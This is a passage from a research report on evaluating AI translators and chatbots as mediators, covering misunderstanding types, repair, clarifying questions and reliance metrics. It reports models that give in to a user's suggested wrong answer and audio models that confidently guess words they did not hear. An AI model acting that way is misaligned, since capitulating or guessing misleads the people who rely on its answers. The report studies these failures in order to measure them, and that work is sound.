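| Governs detection | Repair failure | Nobody checks, or the check does not expose the difference |

Ambiguous wording can be deadly even without a machine in between. In 1977, a pilot in fog at Tenerife radioed that his aircraft was now at takeoff. He meant that it had started its takeoff run, but the controller thought it was waiting on the runway. His aircraft hit another, and 583 people died. An AI mediator adds a risk because it has to choose one reading to translate or summarise. The listener then receives a clear sentence that doesn't show the original was ambiguous.

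Channel and medium distortion usually makes an existing problem worse, as when text removes the tone of voice that would have marked a joke. But it can also cause a misunderstanding by changing the content. The pharmacy conversation is therefore hard to classify. The cause is channel distortion if the app counts as a channel between two people. If it counts as a participant, the father's word was ambiguous and the app mistranslated it, while the pharmacist understood the app's English.

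Abbaschian's scheme supports both answers, so coders need to agree on a rule before they start. Treating the app as a participant is usually more informative because it shows the developer which step failed. Here, the app should have asked which meaning the father intended.

Two other mechanisms affect how people treat each other. The Korean translation in Haznitrama and Oh's benchmark turned a superior's sarcastic question into a sincere one, which could lead to an illocutionary force mismatch. The stiff translation sent to Zhiya could cause attributional distortion if she decided that her friend was cold instead of suspecting the app.

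Repair failure matters most for systems that pass messages between two people. In the multilingual meetings that Čechovič and colleagues recorded, speakers showed signs of noticing more than half of the misunderstandings, even though they were communicating through translation software. Abbaschian therefore overstates the problem in arguing that such a system makes it impossible to detect and recover from errors because nobody in the chain can notice them.

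The scheme is conceptual and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Abbaschian alone coded the nine cases that illustrate it, and six of these are invented or stylised. Nobody has tested whether independent coders would choose the same mechanisms, and most of the underlying evidence is about people rather than AI mediators. An evaluator with a few dozen transcripts would do better to record the three broad roles first and use the finer categories only where coders can reliably tell them apart.

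### Why counting repairs misleads

A program can count how often people say "Sorry, what?" in seconds, but the count alone isn't enough to identify misunderstandings. Few repairs may mean either that people understood each other or that they failed to notice when they didn't.

Suppose two interpreting apps each handle 100 conversations. The first causes 5 misunderstandings, and people repair all of them. The second causes 20, of which people notice and repair 5. Both logs contain 5 repairs, but the second app leaves 15 misunderstandings unrepaired. A developer could also reduce the number of repairs by making bad translations more fluent, since people would notice fewer errors. Evaluators should therefore report how many misunderstandings occurred, what share people noticed, and what share of those they resolved.

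People's willingness to ask also varies. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had participants talk with the chatbot Cleverbot. Some read its replies on a screen, while others heard a person speak them aloud. Only some participants knew that the words came from a chatbot. According to Abbaschian's summary, participants started repairs less often when they used the screen, and even less often when they knew the words came from a chatbot.

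This could distort a comparison between a human interpreter and an AI one. If people ask fewer questions through the AI, it may be because they think asking is pointless. LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot* concludes that people will need better machines, but will also need to expect more of them and make more effort with them. But the participants were talking to Cleverbot itself, whereas someone using an interpreting app is talking to another person and may be willing to question them. Today's chatbots can also use a correction far better than Cleverbot could, so the effect may have shrunk.

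### How AI systems respond to repair

A request for repair helps only if the system responds well to it, and earlier work gave reasons to doubt that systems do. In 2025, Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models received the details of a task gradually. Sato reports that performance fell by 39% on average, mainly because the models became less reliable, and that their ability declined only slightly.

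In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how models respond when a user questions their answers. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not, such as one about rows containing a negative number of crayons. After each answer, they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of the specific answer, or suggested a different number, almost always 36.

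| Model | Recognised an unanswerable problem at first | Kept a right answer to an answerable problem | Corrected a wrong answer to an unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | over 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | at least 97% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 13–46% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 63–92% | about 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |

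The ranges cover the three kinds of challenge. GPT-4o was excellent at keeping its right answers but rarely corrected its wrong ones, while DeepSeek was the best at correcting wrong answers but also abandoned many right ones. Neither is good at repair. An evaluator has to measure both abilities, because a system can do well at keeping right answers by never changing its answer, or at correcting wrong ones by always giving in when challenged.

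The third kind of challenge was especially troublesome. Claude gave the suggested answer, 36, to 1,127 of the unanswerable problems. People often offer a guess for the other side to confirm, but with a model that agrees too readily, this can replace one error with another. If a tenant asks a legal chatbot "So I have 30 days?" and the answer is 14, the chatbot needs to correct the number.

The five models are no longer current, and maths problems are unlike most conversations. In a real misunderstanding, the user would also usually explain what was wrong, which gives the model more information than "Are you sure?"

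In speech, a listener may also miss words. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested seven audio models on two sets of 1,000 spoken items in *Pardon?*. In one recording, a speaker says that Boston is their favourite city, and the model has to name the city. When the researchers covered the word "Boston" with noise, the models named other cities, whereas a good listener would have said that the name was inaudible and asked for it again.

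They scored each model on two things. *C* is the share of questions it answered correctly when the recording contained the necessary words. *R* measures its response when those words were missing, with 1 point for identifying the gap and asking for clarification, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

2 × *C* × *R* ÷ (*C* + *R*)

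This mean stays low unless both parts are high. On the first set, Gemini 2.5 scored 99.5 for answers and 63.0 for repair, for a combined score of 77.2. On the second, which had longer and noisier recordings, it scored 65.7 and 11.2, for a combined score of 19.1. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the first set correctly but scored 1.0 for repair, so a developer who looked only at *C* would not see that it almost never indicated that it had missed a word.

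The results support Fantinuoli's concern that machine interpreters produce a likely sentence when they receive unclear speech, although these models were answering questions, not interpreting. The models did better when the researchers covered a longer stretch of sound. This suggests that short gaps are the most dangerous, and a gap of half a second can be long enough to hide a dose or a date.

The repair score is also hard to interpret by itself. A model would score 50 if it always said "I don't know", or if it asked for the missing word half the time and guessed the other half. These models would be very different for a patient, so an evaluator should report how often a model asks, guesses and says it doesn't know. The test ended after one reply, so it doesn't show whether a model would have used the missing word once somebody repeated it.

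### Finding the turn where it went wrong

When a conversation fails, the cause may lie many turns back. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces Loci, a method for finding that cause. Loci needs a list of everything the user might want. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci takes each remaining possibility and identifies which of the assistant's earlier interpretations would have to be wrong if the user wanted it. Each interpretation's score is the total probability of the possibilities it rules out.

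Suppose a travel assistant has recorded that somebody wants to leave before 6 p.m. and pay under £200, and the traveller rejects the only flight that fits. Three other flights remain:

| Flight | Probability | Ruled out by "before 6 p.m." | Ruled out by "under £200" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, cheap | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evening, expensive | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Morning, expensive | 0.3 | No | Yes |

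The departure time scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and the price scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the assistant should suspect the time first. The scores add up to more than 1 because both interpretations may be wrong at once. Loci keeps the interpretation, checks it with the user or drops it, depending on how high the top score is.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci, a method for finding misunderstandings, on a version of Twenty Questions in which they deliberately introduced misinterpretations. At the highest error rate, the part Loci flagged as most likely wrong was in fact wrong in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In freer conversations in four subject areas, where a model made its own mistakes, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative in each area. The users were simulated, and the method assumes that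 users know what they want and never change their minds.

Llama 3.1 8B was poor at locating its own mistakes. When it picked out the suspect turns, recovery took considerably longer than with Loci. This result comes from only one small model, but it is a good reason not to let an AI mediator code its own transcripts.

A human coder can use the same reasoning without the software. If a customer turns out to have wanted an evening flight, the coder can search the conversation for the first turn that ruled one out. But the search can begin only once somebody knows the conversation failed. The father in the pharmacy didn't reject anything, so Loci would not have started a search.

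### What clarifying questions change

One way to prevent such failures is for the system to ask clarifying questions before it answers. Language models used to do this rarely. Shaikh and colleagues, cited in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that models did far less than people to establish that they had understood. Assistants now ask more often, and Zheng and colleagues studied how these questions affect the people who answer them.

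The 180 participants worked on everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements. For example, the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock personally, then recommend one that matched that preference but would arrive a week after the deadline.

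| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |

The questions made the answers fit participants' tastes better, so participants had less need to ask for changes. Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and checked the answers less carefully, even though Zheng and colleagues had put the same number of errors into both versions. Because the number of errors was fixed, the experiment can't show whether questions make answers more correct.

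Participants were especially likely to miss an error close to something the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with such an error compared with 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. This may be because answering a question feels like successful grounding, so people treat that part of the task as settled. They may also look less critically at a suggestion that suits their taste. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and participants' choices had no lasting consequences for them.

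Other evidence suggests that questions can make answers more accurate, as they did for the Fitbit users who described their symptoms to a chatbot. Whether users benefit overall depends on whether this gain outweighs any increase in how often they accept wrong answers. If people accept 39% of wrong answers without questions and 52% with them, the questions must prevent at least a quarter of all wrong answers to keep the number of accepted errors from rising (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). This assumes the acceptance rates would be the same outside the experiment, but it gives developers a target to test against.

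In the pharmacy, asking the father whether his son had a cold or was constipated would have solved the problem. The app should then also repeat the dose back to him, because he may be less inclined to check it himself.

### Checking that coders agree

Two people who code the same transcript will sometimes disagree about whether a misunderstanding occurred. Evaluators often report the percentage of turns on which coders agree, but this is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 turns as misunderstandings:

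| | Second coder marks the turn | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder marks the turn | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 turns, but in 85 of these neither saw a problem. Of the 15 turns that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 5.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. If both marked 10% of turns at random, they would both mark a turn 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both leave it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% of turns without reading a word. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

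(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. If each coder had marked half of the turns as misunderstandings, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa is also unstable when coders mark so few turns. If the coders had agreed on four misunderstandings instead of five, while still marking ten turns each, kappa would fall to 0.33. An evaluator should therefore publish the full table of counts along with kappa, and have both coders read enough conversations to find several dozen misunderstandings.

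Each category also needs its own agreement figure, because an overall figure can hide a weaker category. In the clarifying-question experiment, two of the researchers sorted 254 written requests into six categories and agreed on 94% of them. Kappa was 0.98 for requests that correctly identified an error, but 0.76 for false alarms, which were very rare.

Coders can practise on conversations that ended badly, where misunderstandings are easier to find. But they need a random sample that includes conversations in which everybody seemed happy to estimate how common misunderstandings are.

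## Measuring decision accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance

Finding a misunderstanding doesn't show how it affected what people did. If a legal chatbot gives the wrong deadline for appealing a parking ticket, one driver may check the date on the ticket and ignore the chatbot, while another relies on the chatbot and misses the real deadline. Evaluators can measure these effects by recording whether the AI was right, what the user decided and, where possible, what the user thought before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers calculate rates from these records in several ways, so two studies that both report "over-reliance" may have counted different things.

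### Accuracy and confidence

Decision accuracy is the simplest measure:

decision accuracy = correct final decisions ÷ all final decisions

If we measure only accuracy, a lucky guess counts as much as a right decision the user was sure of. Ki and colleagues therefore also asked about confidence when they studied English speakers deciding whether to share Spanish translations, and calculated confidence-weighted accuracy. If *c* is the user's confidence from 1 to 5, a right decision scores *c* ÷ 5 and a wrong one scores −*c* ÷ 5, and the measure is the average score over all decisions. A right decision scores 1 at full confidence and 0.2 at the lowest confidence, while a wrong decision at full confidence scores −1.

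It makes sense to count confident mistakes more heavily, because somebody who feels unsure may ask for help before acting. But very different users can get the same score. Somebody who gets all ten decisions right, always with the lowest confidence, scores 0.2, as does somebody who gets six out of ten right and is certain every time.

The score also rises when people who are usually right become more confident, even if they are no better at telling which of their decisions are wrong. At 70% accuracy, raising confidence from 3 to 5 on every decision lifts the score from 0.24 to 0.40. An evaluator should therefore also report average confidence separately for right and wrong decisions.

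### Following the AI when it is wrong

Decision accuracy doesn't show whether users' mistakes came from the AI or from ignoring it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, separated the two with a pair of rates:

over-reliance = wrong final decisions when the AI was wrong ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong

under-reliance = wrong final decisions when the AI was right ÷ all cases where the AI was right

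In a hypothetical example, people use a chatbot to decide whether to appeal against 100 parking tickets, and the developer then replaces the chatbot with a better one.

| | Old chatbot | Better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the chatbot was wrong | 20 | 5 |
| User also wrong in these cases | 12 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Cases where the chatbot was right | 80 | 95 |
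| User wrong in these cases | 8 | 5 |
| Under-reliance | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 5 ÷ 95 = 5% |
| Decision accuracy | 80% | 91% |

Users made 20 mistakes with the old chatbot, 12 of them after wrong advice, and 9 with the better one, 4 of them after wrong advice. Over-reliance still rose, because the better chatbot gave wrong advice far less often and users caught a smaller share of it. A developer who looked only at over-reliance would therefore keep the old chatbot.

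Decision accuracy has the opposite weakness. It shows that users of the better chatbot did well, but not that they caught only one of its five mistakes. This could matter a lot if the parking rules changed and the chatbot gave wrong advice more often.

Neither number shows whether users' own judgement helped. Somebody who always followed the old chatbot's advice would have been right 80% of the time, the same as its users. The users avoided 8 of its mistakes but also rejected good advice 8 times. Somebody who always followed the better chatbot's advice would have been right 95% of the time, four percentage points more than its users. An evaluator therefore also needs to report how accurate the AI is by itself.

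The experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that a design that reduces over-reliance can also make decisions worse. Their 140 participants sorted short news items into three categories with help from an AI. When the AI was right 65% of the time, participants over-relied on it less often if it argued against their first answer than if it only made a recommendation. When it was right 90% of the time, arguing against their first answer increased under-reliance and lowered decision accuracy.

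Over-reliance is also hard to estimate for a good system because it makes few mistakes to study. In the parking example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99% for the better chatbot and from 36% to 81% for the old one, so the apparent increase could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues used 20 news items, so their 90% accurate AI was wrong on only two, and any estimate of over-reliance on it depends on how tricky those two were.

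Researchers can solve this by planting extra errors, but decision accuracy in the test then no longer reflects ordinary use. The evaluator can correct for this. If *e* is the share of cases where the AI is wrong in real life,

expected error rate = *e* × over-reliance + (1 − *e*) × under-reliance

For the better chatbot, this gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.09, which matches its 91% accuracy. The correction assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that people are as watchful when mistakes are rare as when they are common.

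### Counting changes of mind

The formula that Ma and colleagues used counts every wrong decision made with wrong advice, including those by people who would have made the same mistake alone. To find out what the AI changed, researchers can ask for a decision before and after people see its advice. Ki and colleagues did this and defined the two rates differently:

over-reliance = decisions that changed from right to wrong ÷ all decisions

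under-reliance = decisions that started wrong and stayed wrong ÷ all decisions

Every wrong final decision was either right or wrong at the start, so these two rates always add up to the final error rate.

Suppose the users of the old chatbot had first decided alone. The table shows one way they could have reached their 80 right answers.

| | Chatbot wrong (20 cases) | Chatbot right (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
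| Right at first, right at the end | 8 | 54 |
| Right at first, wrong at the end | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong at first, wrong at the end | 6 | 8 |

Ki and colleagues' formula gives an over-reliance of 6 ÷ 100 = 6% and an under-reliance of (6 + 8) ÷ 100 = 14%, which add up to the error rate of 20%. Ma and colleagues' formula gives an over-reliance of 60% and an under-reliance of 10% for the same people.

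Some researchers instead divide by the number of cases where the user and the AI disagreed at first. This example has 40 such cases. The user was right in 14 of them and the chatbot in the other 26. Over-reliance is then 6 ÷ 40 = 15%.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found no agreement on how to measure reliance. Ten took the traditional approach, which compares the final decision with the AI's advice. Another ten looked at cases of initial disagreement and calculated two rates:

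- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which users switched to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. In the example it is 18 ÷ 26 = 69%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which users kept the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. In the example it is 8 ÷ 14 = 57%.

The remaining two studies asked whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

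The relative rates show most clearly whether people can tell good advice from bad, because they exclude cases where the user and the AI agreed. But they also exclude the six cases where both were wrong from the start. Those drivers still made the wrong decision about their tickets, and the chatbot made them less likely to discover the mistake.

There are four ways to end up with a wrong answer, and the three approaches agree on only two of them.

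| User at first | AI | Ma and colleagues | Ki and colleagues | Relative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Too little reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Too much reliance on the AI |
| Right | Right | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Not counted |

A person who starts with a wrong answer, gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it is counted as over-reliant in one study and under-reliant in another. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the counts for every combination of first answer, AI answer and final answer, as in the parking example, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

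Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, then asked again afterwards. Asking for the first answer may itself change what people do. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the techniques that researchers use to make people think harder and rely less on AI. People at home often ask a chatbot before forming a view, so these experiments may underestimate how often they follow bad advice. An evaluator could check this by asking a randomly chosen group only for a final answer, after they have seen the advice.

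### Four aids for judging a translation

For each translation of COVID-19 information, participants in the study by Ki and colleagues could either approve it for sharing with a neighbour or ask for a bilingual person to review it first. Of the 73 people who took part, the analysis included 72, with 18 for each of four aids:

- Highlighted errors marked words in the Spanish text that a quality-checking model considered wrong.
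- A written assessment, by the language model Llama 3 70B, described the quality of the translation in fewer than three sentences.
- A backtranslation came from Google Translate.
- A question table showed AskQE's questions and both sets of answers.

Five bilingual people judged 40 translations. Ki and colleagues kept 20 on which the five largely agreed, ten safe and ten unsafe. Each participant judged all 20 before and after seeing the aid, which gave 360 pairs of decisions per aid.

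| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 35.6% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 28.3% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 23.1% |

The last column is the final error rate. In each row, it differs by less than one percentage point from the error rate implied by the published accuracy.

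People with the question table made the most accurate final decisions, but they were also slightly more accurate at the start. Accuracy improved about as much with the backtranslation (11.3 points) as with the question table (10.6 points), and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The written assessment improved accuracy by a smaller but significant 5.9 points. The gain from highlighted errors was not significant, which is unsurprising because participants couldn't read the highlighted Spanish words. One participant complained that the aid flagged mistakes without explaining what the words meant.

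Confidence-weighted accuracy rose in every group. It rose most in the group that saw the question table, from 0.28 to 0.49, but that group had already scored significantly higher than the group with highlighted errors before either saw an aid.

Nobody in the study judged the translations a second time without an aid, so part of each gain may have come from thinking again. The reported standard errors also match those calculated by treating all 360 decisions per aid as independent, although the decisions came from only 18 people. This makes the differences between the aids, especially the smaller ones, look more reliable than they are.

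The formula for under-reliance counts everyone who started wrong and stayed wrong, whatever the aid showed them. The label is misleading here because it suggests that participants had good help and failed to use it. When the quality-checking model found nothing to highlight, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors". Someone who approved a dangerous translation, read this message and approved the translation again would count as under-reliant despite doing what the aid suggested. Of the 92 cases of under-reliance with highlighted errors, 66 involved unsafe translations that people approved both before and after seeing the aid. The published figures don't show how many of these people received poor feedback and how many ignored good feedback.

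Evaluators can also analyse the same decisions by treating the translation itself as the AI's output. Approving an unsafe translation is then over-reliance as Ma and colleagues define it, and holding back a safe one is under-reliance.

| Aid | Unsafe translations approved | Safe translations held back |
|---|---|---|
| None (all participants at first) | 49.1% | 26.7% |
| Highlighted errors | 45.4% | 24.7% |
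| Written assessment | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| Backtranslation | 37.8% | 19.5% |
| Question table | 31.3% | 15.2% |

Highlighted errors led to less over-reliance than the written assessment by the change-of-mind formula (10.0% compared with 13.3%), but people who saw the highlights approved more of the unsafe translations (45.4% compared with 31.9%). The highlights made fewer decisions worse partly because they changed fewer decisions overall (88 out of 360, compared with 117).

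The written assessment helped people reject unsafe translations about as well as the question table did, but it also led them to reject some safe ones. In 31 of the 48 cases counted as over-reliance with this aid, someone had correctly approved a safe translation and then decided to hold it back. These people relied too much on the assessment and too little on the translation, so an evaluator who reports over-reliance should always state what people relied on.

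Which aid is better therefore depends on how harmful each mistake is. Sending a safe translation for review wastes some time, while sharing an unsafe one could harm the neighbour's health. Even with the question table, people approved nearly a third of the unsafe translations. They were also poor judges of which aid helped, since they gave the written assessment, backtranslation and question table the same average helpfulness rating, 4.39 out of 5.

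Half of the translations in this test were unsafe, far more than most users of a good translation app would see. If only 5% were unsafe, people using the question table would approve about 16 unsafe translations in every 1,000 and hold back about 144 safe ones. Many users might stop checking if about eight out of ten warnings were unnecessary, and a short experiment would not detect this.

### Relying on translations that people can't check

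Unlike participants in that study, who could ask for a review if they were unsure, the 452 museum visitors in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues had to use each translation to choose between two pictures. Of these visitors, 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well.

Each visitor saw four translated messages. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors of one kind. One group saw awkward wording that still pointed to the right picture, such as "bristle instrument". A second group saw errors of meaning that still left the right choice clear, and a third saw errors of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

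Xiao and colleagues sometimes used the same mistranslation to test both harmless and misleading errors of meaning, changing only the pictures. One Spanish message described several small screens, but the English version read "There were several girls in glasses." In the harmless version, the right picture showed screens featuring women in glasses, so the translation still led readers to it. In the misleading version, the right picture showed a set of framed screens and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses. An evaluator with only the text could not have known which version would cause a mistake.

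| Knowledge of Spanish | Errors that visitors noticed | Errors that made their choices worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Misleading errors |
| Some | Awkward errors | Misleading errors |
| Good | All three kinds | None |

Knowing some Spanish didn't protect people from the errors that sent them to the wrong place. A developer who tested an app on people who knew a little Spanish might hear many complaints about awkward wording and few about these more serious errors.

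Visitors' confidence did not help identify the misleading errors either. Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but the kind of error had no significant effect on confidence. An app that offered extra help only to users who said they felt unsure would therefore miss many of those it had misled.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language over-rely on translations because they don't know what else to do, not because they are confident the translations are correct. Visitors who saw misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, so some did try to check. But the comparison didn't help those who knew too little Spanish to do it well.

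This explanation is plausible, but participants also couldn't ask the woman in the story to rephrase her message or look for somebody who spoke Spanish, as they might in real life. A fairer test of over-reliance would offer these options and record how often people used them. This matters to developers because a warning that a translation may be wrong is little help to users who have no other way to understand the message. A backtranslation or a button that asks the sender to rephrase would let them check or clarify it.

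After the task, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average rating out of 5 was 3.00 among those who had seen harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 for misleading errors and 2.81 for awkward ones. The awkward errors did no damage, but they reduced willingness at least as much as the errors that sent people to the wrong picture. Even the small effect of the misleading errors probably depended on visitors learning after each choice whether they were right. Outside the study, someone who walks to the wrong part of a museum may never find out that the app caused the mistake.

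### How AI analyses change clinical decisions

People who know a subject have a better chance of checking an AI's advice about it. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change their answers. The models ranged from GPT-5.1 to small versions of Llama.

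Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Participants changed from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases per model. This figure, which Cheng and colleagues call the harmful rate, has the same formula as over-reliance in the study by Ki and colleagues, so it looks small partly because it divides by all cases. Separate rates for each starting point are more informative:

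| Participant's first answer | Change | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Corrected it | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Right | Changed it to a wrong one | 5.6% | 10.3% |

Participants who started with the right answer usually kept it, even when the model was wrong. Under-reliance was the larger problem. Participants who started with a wrong answer corrected it only 36.4% of the time when the model was right. The models gave the right answer in 65.0% of cases overall, so participants would have done better on average by copying the models' answers. The gap between model and participant accuracy was much larger for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 93.4% of its questions correctly, but only 20% of the participants' answers changed from wrong to right after they read its analysis.

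The table also shows that people don't simply accept or reject an AI's answer. In 32 cases, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one after reading an analysis with a wrong conclusion. Perhaps the analysis contained a useful fact or made them think again. Other participants abandoned a right answer even though the model had given the same answer. None of the usual formulas describes these cases well.

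Cheng and colleagues focused mainly on wording. They use "rhetorical misalignment" for a failure in which the way a model presents information leads people to a worse decision than they would reach by using the same information rationally. In one case, a patient with earwax could hear well, but the model suggested that the earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. A participant whose first answer was right wrote that this possibility had persuaded them to change it.

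Participants' explanations are weak evidence about the effect of wording, because participants wrote them after learning the correct answer, when it is easy to blame the AI for a mistake. Cheng and colleagues attributed 58.9% of the explanations they coded to authority bias, because the participant had deferred to the AI as an expert. But participants explained helpful changes as well as harmful ones, and deferring to a more accurate model is often sensible.

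The experiment with people also couldn't separate the effect of wording from that of content, because each model chose both. Cheng and colleagues tested wording separately by giving all the models the same facts to present, but they replaced the participants with two simulated decision-makers, one instructed to reason by the rules of probability and the other to show common human biases. The rational decision-maker was right 80.1% of the time with text by Llama 3.1 8B and 92.3% with text by GPT-5.1, while the biased one was right 74.0% and 91.9% of the time. This suggests that the strongest models' wording does little damage, but a language model told to act biased may not respond to wording as a doctor would.

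A direct test would give clinicians the same facts in either the model's wording or neutral wording and compare their decisions. Without that test, the study is better evidence that people underuse good analyses than that rhetoric misleads them. Even that evidence is limited, because participants reported their own training and their first answers were wrong more than half the time. Experienced doctors might be better at recognising when a model was right.

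### Advice with no single right answer

All these formulas require a decision that is clearly right or wrong, but much of the help that people get from AI mediators doesn't involve one. For example, if an assistant rewrites a worker's email to the boss, the worker may keep the opening, delete an apology and change the deadline. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that measures based on accepting or rejecting advice fail because users can accept part of an answer, the AI's influence builds up over many turns, and success means different things in different tasks.

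An evaluator can score each part of a multi-part answer separately. In the deliberation study by Ma and colleagues, people estimated an applicant's chance of getting into graduate school. Participants and the AI gave opinions on separate aspects, such as grades and research ability, and discussed the ones on which they disagreed. The researchers found that this could improve both decision accuracy and appropriate reliance compared with an AI that explained a fixed recommendation. For a parking ticket appeal, an evaluator could similarly record whether the driver accepted the chatbot's view of the rule, the deadline and the evidence. The evaluator could then mark the deadline as right or wrong, even if there is no single correct way to word the appeal.

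For numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a tenant thinks a broken boiler justifies £400 in compensation, a chatbot suggests £800 and the tenant asks for £700. The weight of advice is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75, because the tenant moved three quarters of the way to the chatbot's figure. This measures the chatbot's influence, but not whether £700 was a sensible amount. To assess that, the evaluator could ask several housing lawyers for a reasonable range and count how often users end up inside it.

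For writing, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's text with what the user finally produced. One measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which evaluators can divide by the length of the text. Suppose an assistant suggests "I would be grateful if you could repair the boiler by Friday" and the tenant changes "Friday" to "Monday". One word in twelve has changed, a distance of 0.08, which looks like almost complete reliance. But the tenant may have read the message carefully and corrected the only detail that mattered.

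People can also write something similar to an AI's text without having seen it, because they are writing about the same thing. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, accounted for this by comparing all participants' writing with the same AI text, including that of people who had worked without it. The 47 participants answered questions about a short story by O. Henry. The AI offered a complete answer for an analytical task, and key points and a structure for a creative task. Participants who had seen the complete answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment.

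Welzel and Vincent checked the suggestions beforehand and included nothing misleading, so their experiment measures how much people adopted from the AI, not over-reliance. An evaluator could adapt it by planting a false claim in the suggestion and counting how many people repeat it. The type of help also varied with the task, so it is hard to tell whether complete answers influence people more than outlines do.

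In a long conversation, the AI may influence people well before they make a decision. A roommate who wants an apology might talk to an AI dispute mediator and leave wanting money instead, although the mediator never recommended it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much users adopt from the AI at each turn. The evaluator could ask the roommate to state their preferred outcome before the conversation, halfway through and at the end, and then examine the turns before any change. Asking too often would interrupt the conversation and might make people more careful than usual.

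Evaluators can also record whether people check what they are told, for example by opening a source or asking a follow-up question. Ibrahim and colleagues note that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of over-reliance even when the usual measures show no problem. A user who accepts 50 correct answers without checking any of them has made no mistakes yet, but would probably miss the first wrong one. Checking takes time, though, so someone who skips it when the stakes are low may be using their time well.

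Ibrahim and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to define reliance by its results. Relying on the AI would count as appropriate reliance if the user achieved the desired outcome and as over-reliance if they did not. Under-reliance would mean failing without the AI when relying on it would have brought success. This approach can work for tasks with no correct text, and the evaluator can wait days or weeks for the outcome if necessary.

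Nobody has yet shown that these definitions work in practice, and because they depend on the outcome of the case, they don't distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. A driver who follows sound legal advice but loses because the adjudicator made a mistake would count as over-reliant, while one who follows bad advice but wins because the council lost the paperwork would count as having relied appropriately. Under-reliance is even harder to identify, because it depends on what would have happened if the same person had used the AI.

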